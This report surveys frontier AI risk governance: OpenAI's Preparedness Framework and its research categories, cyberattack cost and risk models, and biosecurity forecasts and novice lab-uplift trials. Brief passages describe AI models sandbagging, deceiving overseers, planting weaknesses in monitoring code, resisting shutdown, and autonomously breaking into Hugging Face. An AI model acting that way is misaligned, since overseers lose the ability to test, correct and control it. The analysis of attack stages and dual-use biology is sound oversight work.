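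To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests with warning scores set in advance. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses and gives it the best tools available, so that the results approximate what a determined attacker could extract. The Safety Advisory Group can then conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

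OpenAI does rank threats by severity within one tracked category, which covers biological and chemical threats. It promises safeguards against both, but it prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, and it uses those tests as indicators for the whole category. This saves effort when a model's biological and chemical skills rise together, but the tests could miss a model that is unusually strong in chemistry and weak in biology.

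### When a rival releases a similar model

If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) made this clause sound broader, reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously promised not to release anything above "medium risk".

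The argument for the clause is based on marginal risk, the risk that one more release adds to existing risk. If criminals can already download a model that writes working exploits, strict limits on an equally capable model protect few people and inconvenience many defenders. OpenAI says its promise to stay more protective than the rival guards against a race to the bottom.

The clause's weakness is that it makes the least careful developer the reference point. If five companies adopted it, each could keep its safeguards slightly stronger than those of one careless rival and conclude that its own release added little risk. The clause is also hard to reconcile with the fixed 2021 baseline. OpenAI measures a biological capability against a world without frontier AI, so it won't discount a model's capability because other models already match it, but it may relax the safeguards for that reason.

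### Capabilities that are hard to measure

Nuclear help did not vanish from the framework. OpenAI put it among five "Research Categories", which are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. The other four are:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction
- sandbagging
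- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting weaknesses in the code that monitors it

One objection to the "measurable" criterion is that it can exclude a grave danger from the tracked list because nobody knows how to test for it. The most worrying abilities may even be the hardest to test for, because a model that can sandbag or deceive its overseers can spoil the tests meant to detect this. OpenAI concedes that its threat models for long-range autonomy and replication are "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny that tracked categories get.

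OpenAI would reply that it still studies such dangers through its research categories. It commits to developing threat models for these categories, investing in better tests and publishing summaries where feasible, and it can later move a category to the tracked list. Some research categories also impose requirements now. If OpenAI suspects sandbagging, it must find a way to overcome it or use a conservative upper estimate of the model's real ability. A model that has long-range autonomy and has reached High or Critical in a tracked category needs a report on safeguards against misalignment.

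This is a good answer for sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which are dangerous mainly because they weaken protection against other harms. It is much less satisfying for nuclear weapons or self-replication, because a research category has no High or Critical threshold, so no finding in it automatically triggers a halt. Still, the criterion is defensible, since a threshold that nobody can test would stop either every model or none. A middle course, based on OpenAI's own rule on sandbagging, would be to assume the upper end of what the evidence allows when a grave capability is hard to measure, until better tests exist.

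### The dispute over persuasion

Version 1 tracked persuasion, but version 2 neither tracks it nor lists it as a research category. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) pointed out that recent OpenAI models had already risen to "medium" on persuasion when the company stopped specifically evaluating it. OpenAI evidently had some way to measure persuasion, so it probably didn't drop the category for failing the "measurable" criterion.

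OpenAI states only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", and refers to its definition of severe harm. It argues that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling AI-generated content. It handles the rest through bans on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations into influence operations, and the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, which covers helping users make their own decisions. But OpenAI also admitted that its current models don't fully reflect the new text, and describing good behaviour does not measure how persuasive a model could be if a propagandist used it.

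The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds the reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but notes that the Critical level in version 1 described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Labels on AI-generated images would be little help against such a model. He also argues that a preparedness framework is meant to track dangers long before they arrive, so the modest abilities of present models are no reason to stop tracking persuasion.

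The two sides are partly talking about different levels of the same ability. OpenAI's argument works for ordinary disinformation, where the harm is gradual, many people contribute to it, and a company's safeguards can reach only a small part of the problem. It doesn't work for the extreme case in version 1, because a system that could persuade almost anyone to do almost anything could persuade a laboratory worker to hand over a pathogen, which would easily meet the severe-harm definition. OpenAI seems to recognise part of this. Its description of long-range autonomy includes "successful social engineering attacks", meaning attacks that trick people into granting access, so the framework still covers persuasion as part of another danger.

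Which capabilities belong on the list also depends on the definition of severe harm. Someone who counts the loss of free elections as a severe harm will want persuasion on the list, while someone who counts only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses may not, and tests can't settle that disagreement.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published later, in May 2026, has a section on harmful manipulation. The framework also covers cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI describes it as applying the company's existing approach to specific regulatory obligations. The company therefore assesses manipulation where regulation requires it, but leaves it out of the separate framework that contains the halt rule.

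### How other lists treat the same capability

Holden Karnofsky proposed a set of criteria in a sketch of "tripwire capabilities" that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in December 2024, four months before version 2. A tripwire is a capability that obliges the developer to have strong protections in place, or to stop, once a model has it. Karnofsky wants each one to have a plausible threat model and very high potential for damage if the developer takes no precautions. He also wants a description clear enough to help people design tests, and a fair chance that the capability will arrive soon.

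Karnofsky's criteria overlap with OpenAI's "plausible", "severe" and "measurable". His measurement requirement is looser, because he asks for a description that can guide future tests, which is easier to supply than tests that already track the harm closely. He has no equivalent of "instantaneous or irremediable", and he includes persuasion among his candidate tripwires. He frames it as a large rise in the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion, or how many minds a campaign can change per dollar, which an evaluator could estimate with an experiment.

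Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. Much like OpenAI's tracked list, it covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the acceleration of AI research. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. On manipulation, the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 taxonomy of the risks that such company frameworks manage is closer to OpenAI's list, as it centres on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour.

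An exceptionally persuasive model with no other dangerous skill could reach a formal threshold at Google DeepMind but none in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, even though both companies say they are guarding against severe harm. An overseer comparing their reports should check which capabilities each company looked for before concluding that one model is safer than the other.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

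On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework. It said the revision was urgent because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. It wanted a broader approach that would combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. Version 2 focuses mostly on the decision to release a model, but the break-in happened during an internal test.

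Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) both date most of the framework to 2023. This understates the changes of April 2025, which included the five criteria, the research categories and the current definitions of High and Critical.

OpenAI appears not to have published the rewrite by early December 2026, so version 2 seems to still be in force. OpenAI did use version 2 after announcing the rewrite. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, quotes version 2's Critical cybersecurity threshold and designates Astra as the first model to meet it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says the company was still "working on a framework" for its new practices, which include written, evidence-based arguments about risk before a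 major training run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. On the public record, the first Critical model came before the update. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, and it did tighten its safeguards in the meantime, but outsiders have to piece together its current rules from an old framework and a series of later posts.

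There is also some doubt about who applies those rules. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, suggests a different kind of threshold, in which developers agree on shared limits based largely on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score usually means a more capable model. To pass the first limit, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor the model reliably. Perplexity is much easier to measure than help with a bioweapon, and it might give early warning of dangers nobody has thought to list. But two models with the same score could differ greatly in how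 much they could help a virologist or a hacker, so overseers would still need separate tests to find out which harm to guard against.

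## Cyberattacks: ranking abilities by the step they make cheaper

OpenAI treats cybersecurity as a single category, but an attack on a company takes many steps, and a model may be very good at one and useless at the next. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose ranking a model's cyber skills by how much each one lowers an attacker's costs. They argue that advanced attacks have been too expensive for most people to attempt, since finding an unknown software flaw, for example, can take an expert months. If AI did much of that work, many more people could attempt such attacks.

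### From real attacks to tests

Rodriguez and colleagues start with a basket of typical attacks, like the fixed basket of goods statisticians price to measure inflation. To fill it, they studied investigators' records of actual breaches and more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat analysts had catalogued. They chose seven attack types that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. These include phishing (tricking people with fake messages), malicious software, and attacks through flaws that defenders don't yet know about.

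They divide each attack into the seven stages of a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker scouts the target, prepares tools, delivers them, exploits a weakness, installs a foothold, controls it from outside, and finally steals or disrupts something.

The next step is to find the bottlenecks, the stages that require the most resources from attackers. Ten security experts at Google estimated the resources a colleague of median skill would need, without AI, to repeat 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it used at least 10% of the total. The team then picks tests aimed at the bottlenecks. These can measure how long a model takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets. The results are supposed to feed into a "cost differential score", which is higher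 for a model that makes attacks cheaper.

### Why a better test score can matter less

Suppose an attack has five stages that take 100 hours in total. Model A cuts the time for the first stage by 90%, and model B halves the time for the third.

| Stage | Hours without AI | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
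| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 95.5 | 70 |

Model B's skill has the greater threat value because it saves 30 hours per attack, while model A's saves 4.5. A gang with 1,000 working hours a year could carry out ten attacks without AI, still ten with model A, and 14 with model B. Model A would look better in a test report, however, because it made a 90% improvement on its test and model B made a 50% one. To save 30 hours without shortening the third stage, a model would have to cut the time spent on the other four by 75%.

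The order can change as models improve. If a later model cut the time for the third stage by 90%, to six hours, the 15-hour stage would become the longest, and an overseer would have to redo the ranking.

Halving the work in the third stage helps only attackers who can already do that stage. A beginner gains nothing until the model can do the part he can't, and then he may suddenly be able to carry out the whole attack.

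### The 2025 results, and what came after

In the survey of past attacks, preparing the tools used about 36% of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases. Scouting used 19%. These averages depend heavily on a few cases. The final stage cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 without SolarWinds, a large espionage operation from 2020.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model could use up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11: both of the trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It often made small typing errors in its commands or kept trying minor variations of an approach that had failed.

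The model did best at staying hidden, with a 40% success rate, followed by 30% for writing malicious software, 11% for scouting and about 6% for exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues consider staying hidden relevant mainly to installing a foothold and controlling it, two stages that the experts had estimated at only about 3% and 6% of an attack's cost. So the model's best skill belonged to the cheapest stages, as with model A in the example. A ranking by cost alone doesn't show that this skill can still do harm, because detection can end an attack however little the attacker spent on avoiding it.

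The team published success rates and a heat map of possible savings, but no cost differential score, so the last part of the method was still a plan. The team concluded that AI at the time mostly added speed and scale, and did not give attackers breakthrough abilities.

That conclusion is now out of date. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and that by October Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. Since then, OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI has rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute now tests models on attacks against a whole simulated network.

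### Adding the chance of success

Attackers care about the chance of success as well as cost, because a cheap step that usually fails can still stop an attack. SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to estimate how test scores translate into chances of success.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of one step in an attack on a large company, creating and deploying working malware. Forecasters in an earlier study had estimated that a criminal group had a 25% chance of completing this step without AI. The researchers showed security experts five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty. The fastest human teams had taken seven minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with help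 from an AI system that could solve that task but none harder.

They put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question, and the team discarded two sets of answers because those experts had misread the question.

The second range is wide mostly because two discussion groups disagreed. On the fourth task, the final estimates in group A were between 55% and 60%, while both remaining experts in group B said 33%. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that could solve such tasks would help them a lot. Group B thought that isolated puzzles were a poor guide to real attacks, which involve many connected problems. The discussion seems to have widened the gap, since one expert in group A moved from 40% to 55% after seeing the others' higher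 figures.

More puzzles would not settle this, because the groups disagreed about what solving a puzzle proves. The pilot team recommends measuring uplift directly.

### One chain from a test score to dollars

SaferAI's later work covers nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, Murray and colleagues estimate:

expected yearly damage = (number of attackers) × (attempts per attacker) × (chance of success) × (damage per success)

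Their most detailed example is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, aimed at firms with 75 to 250 employees. The estimate starts from two test scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55% on Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent's 12.5% on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. The team converts each score into the hardest task the AI can solve. Estimators then judge how an AI at that level would change each factor, including the chance of getting through each step of the attack. Multiplying the chances for all the steps gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

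| Factor | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million |
| Expected damage per year | $102 million | about $240 million |

The last column is a rough calculation that multiplies together the most likely value of each factor and leaves the number of attempts unchanged. Murray and colleagues instead run simulations that draw from the whole range of each estimate.

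Much of the uncertainty exists before AI is considered. Nobody has counted the gangs, so the team assumed 700 criminal affiliates worldwide, supposed that about 200 were groups of the right size, and then estimated what share attacked firms of this size in this way. That left ten gangs, with a plausible range from one to 40. For attempts per gang, a calculation from staffing gave a ceiling of 150 a year and past data suggested 350, so the team settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. Damage per successful attack could be from about $0.35 million to $1.9 million. Even if the 6.4% were exactly right, treating these three ranges as independent gives a total whose upper end is roughly 90 times its lower end.

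The team checked its model against recorded ransom payments. If every criminal affiliate earned as much per person as these gangs do in the model, ransom payments worldwide would total about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million recorded for 2024. This rough match makes a wildly wrong answer less likely, although the check relies on the same assumed number of affiliates.

Adding AI requires more guesswork. The team links the size of the ransom to Cybench because Cybench contains cryptography puzzles, but concedes that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark. Small errors also compound across the steps of an attack. The ransomware chain has nine uncertain steps, so an estimator who was 5% too high on each would overstate the chance of success by 55%.

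The AI column also relies on simulated experts. Nine human specialists gave estimates for this scenario, but repeating that for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts. Its estimates were close to the human ones for probabilities, but up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. The human estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as high as the model's. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, lists four checks on the simulated experts, such as whether they can tell hard tasks from easy ones and how their trends compare with those of human groups. None of the four compares their estimates with the results of real attacks.

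The simulated experts may even have reversed some findings. AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios but reduced it in state espionage and in ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the reductions. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average by removing the rare, very expensive outcomes. An overseer who saw only the final figures might conclude that AI was making espionage less dangerous.

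Ranking the steps has a similar problem. According to these models, AI helps most with getting into a system, running malicious code and causing the final damage, whereas the Google experts had found that attackers spent most on preparing tools and scouting. The two results don't really conflict, because Murray and colleagues often set the chance of success for preparation and scouting at 100% and count any improvement in them under later steps. An AI model that was excellent at scouting would therefore seem to help with later steps instead.

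Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that experts could see exactly where they disagree. In the ransomware example, someone who doubts the $102 million can look up the assumed number of gangs and replace it.

### Wide bands instead of exact figures

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) avoids exact figures from the start. Probabilistic risk assessment is a way of tracing how things could go wrong in a complex system and estimating how likely and how harmful each one would be. It became prominent during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core.

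In the version for AI, assessors trace how a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access could each lead to harm in society. They rate the likelihood and severity of each path to harm in coarse bands, for example one for each power of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card with overall risk estimates.

Wide bands make the uncertainty harder to overlook. If a harm has a likelihood between 1% and 10% and would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, the expected loss is between $1 million and $100 million. That range is too wide for choosing between two similar risks, but it can show that one risk is thousands of times larger than another. An executive who reads only the overall rating on the report card could still miss the uncertainty.

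The method is also weaker when engineers apply it to AI. In a power network, they can combine the known failure rates of generators, cables and switches. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network doesn't divide into parts like these, and that an AI system may fail in ways that nobody has put on the diagram. They compare such a system to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

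### Limits on risk or limits on ability

If these estimates were reliable, overseers could use them to set a risk threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that such thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they apply directly to the harm people want to prevent. Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight.

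A risk threshold could also help an overseer compare different kinds of danger. Koessler and colleagues expect it to make spending on safety more consistent, and to make it harder for a company to decide what counts as acceptable after seeing its own results. It doesn't commit anyone to a particular safeguard before people know which ones work.

Their main objection is that estimating risks from AI is extremely hard. A company that has to stay below a limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. And somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable in return for the benefits.

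Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise in which companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. They also think that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The ransomware figures support this caution. Suppose a regulator allowed a model to add at most $100 million a year to the expected damage in that scenario. By the rough calculation above, the AI of October 2025 added about $138 million, so it would fail. If there were a tenth as many gangs as assumed, which is within the team's range, it would add about $14 million and pass. The decision would depend on a guess about organised crime that has nothing to do with the model. Testers can instead run a model on a BountyBench task to see whether it solves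 it. They still need a reason to draw the line at that task rather than an easier one, and a rough risk model is better than none for making that choice.

Attacks with no precedent are a more serious problem for risk thresholds. Murray and colleagues left out scenarios that seemed unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, because hobbyists generally can't do this today. Yet one of overseers' main fears is that AI will give unskilled people such abilities. The team acknowledges that if nobody makes a certain kind of attack now, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any amount of uplift still gives zero. All nine scenarios also have human attackers, so none fits the break-in at Hugging Face, where AI models acted on their own.

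Capability thresholds work better here because they don't need a history of past attacks. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, includes carrying out new kinds of attack. Someone still has to think of the ability in advance and find a way to test it, but nobody has to guess how many people will use it. An overseer can use the risk models to decide which familiar attacks to defend against first. But a low total risk estimate is a poor reason to release an AI model, since every attack nobody thought to include counts as zero.

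## Biological weapons: testing whether experts understood the danger

Nobody is known to have started an epidemic with AI help, so forecasts of that risk can't be checked against past cases. But the experts who make these forecasts also predict things that happen within months, such as a model's score on a test or the result of a laboratory trial. They have done this at least twice in biology. They underestimated how soon AI models would match top virologists on a written test, and overestimated how much AI models would help beginners in a laboratory. Overseers can look for mistakes in their own thinking the same way, by making short-term predictions and comparing them with the results.

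### What the experts forecast

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, released *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which it called the largest study of expert views on how AI might enable bioweapons. The participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. Most of the experts (78%) had doctorates, and 27 of them knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

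The experts estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Then they estimated it again under various assumptions about what AI could do.

| What the experts assumed | Median estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
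| The same influenza scenario, with safeguards | 0.4% |

If the yearly risk stayed at 0.3% for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3%. At 1.5% a year it would be about 14%.

Under the safeguards in the last row, developers keep their models' parameters private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Governments also require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% risk is for the influenza scenario, where the starting point was 1.25%, not 1.5%.

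The experts gave a slightly higher risk if an AI got a good test score than if half of all non-experts could make live influenza, although the second is much closer to an actual catastrophe. Perhaps they took the test score as a sign that AI would also help trained scientists, or help with worse pathogens than influenza. Or the difference may be noise in the medians of a small group. Either way, the table is more reliable for the rough size of the expected rise than for which capability is more dangerous.

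Most of the experts thought AI would reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives a median forecast of after 2030 for AI matching the virology team. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The median forecast was at least five years too late, and the condition that the experts thought would raise the risk fivefold was already true when FRI published their answers.

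### The test behind the finding

The test was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* says it has 322 questions. SecureBio had about three dozen leading experts answer portions of it, and they averaged 22%. Recent AI models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of the top human virologists. Five teams of virologists took the test to set the threshold for the FRI comparison, and the AI had to match the best team.

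Good virologists could average 22% on this test, because the questions are meant to be hard and virology has many specialties. But METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that o3 beat 94% of virologists even on questions from their own specialties.

Many of the questions include images, which makes some published scores hard to compare. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an AI model called Beam, counts 279 questions in the full test and leaves out the 172 that need an image. Experts scored 21.1% on the remaining text-only questions. An overseer comparing two models' scores should therefore check that both took the same part of the test.

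The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge useful for misuse, not the whole process of misuse. A model that scores 61% gets 39% of the questions wrong. A virologist might notice many of those errors, but a beginner would have to run the experiment to discover them.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Earlier controlled studies had mostly asked people to write plans or look up information. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that OpenAI found at most a mild and statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4 among 100 participants, and that RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. Neither study could show how well people would perform in a laboratory.

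Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added in August. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

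The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus they made was harmless. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The staff gave the participants goals but no instructions, and the participants had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

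Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be statistically significant.

The AI group did better on some smaller measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team monitored. Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the AI might have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main outcome they registered in advance.

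The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates it observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into virologists, but only weakly supports the conclusion that they made no difference.

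### How a high score and a null result can both be true

The simplest explanation is that the test and the trial measured different things. Virologists wrote the test questions, so each one contains the right technical terms and the relevant details. A novice with a dish of dying cells has to work out which details matter before asking a model for help, and then has to judge its answer. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has interviewed veterans of Cold War bioweapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

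Some of the loss happens even without a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by Scale AI and others, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with AI help were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI beat the human experts, though their score of 28% was about half of what recent models score alone.

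Physical work adds its own obstacles. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show how to keep a dish sterile or what healthy cells look like. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Heavy users of the models did no better than light users.

A gain in one task can also raise overall success by too little for a trial of this size to detect. Suppose AI raises success in cell culture from 55% to 69%, as it may have done in the trial, but only one in ten of those who succeed can finish the other two tasks, with or without AI. Overall success then rises from 5.5% to 6.9%, or about one extra person in a group of 77.

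Bad advice from the models was another cause, and possibly a big one. For SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They examined a step that needs no manual skill, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 27 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method to join them.

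That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. This is a 41% success rate at the manual part, compared with 21% if all 56 original participants are counted. The 29 may also have been more careful workers in general, so 41% could be too high an estimate for everyone else. Even so, bad advice caused some of the failures that looked like a lack of manual skill. This affects how long the null result will last, because developers can fix bad advice by training a better model.

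### Evidence on newer models

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and handle poorly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. According to Hindustan Times, Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026, but no results appear to be public yet.

Other recent work supports the same conclusion but does not settle it. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) claims that laboratory results show frontier models helping non-experts from start to finish. This claim is much stronger than anything Hong and colleagues found. Before giving it the same weight, an overseer should ask how the results compare with those of people who had only the internet. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a test of AI agents on tasks that combine biology and software,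 in which the leading models match or exceed human experts. In one demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions that made a laboratory robot successfully assemble DNA. A robot like this could replace some of the manual skill that the novices lacked.

Active Site's trial also tested no experts, who may matter most. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology is partly about them. In METR's post on the trial, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, calls for pilot studies of expert uplift now because those studies will be harder to run. Teams of experts are difficult to recruit, and success is difficult to define when the task is new research.

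Even novice trials are slow. This one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti suggests running a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that companies run before each release can still be trusted. He accepts that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, so the results would come too late for a model that people have already downloaded.

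### Predicting the result first

Before the trial's results came out, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report how many novices the median forecaster expected to complete all three core tasks:

| Group | With internet only | With AI as well |
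|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, although they knew the most about the work. The groups are small and the differences aren't statistically significant, so this doesn't prove that virologists are bad forecasters. But most of their error was about beginners working without AI, perhaps because people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn.

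Overseers can easily run this check on themselves. Before the safety team presents a result, each board member writes down the success rate they expect without AI, the rate they expect with it, and a range for each. Asking for both rates helps locate a mistake. Someone who predicts 30% without AI and 40% with it has misjudged novices, while someone who predicts 7% and 40% has misjudged the AI model.

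After several predictions, an overseer can calculate a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who says 0.5 every time always gets 0.25. Here are five invented predictions:

| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
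| The model doubles novices' success at making a virus | 0.1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| It breaks into a well-protected test network | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| It beats experts on a chemistry exam | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| It writes phishing messages that fool most readers | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| It halves the time researchers need for a project | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |

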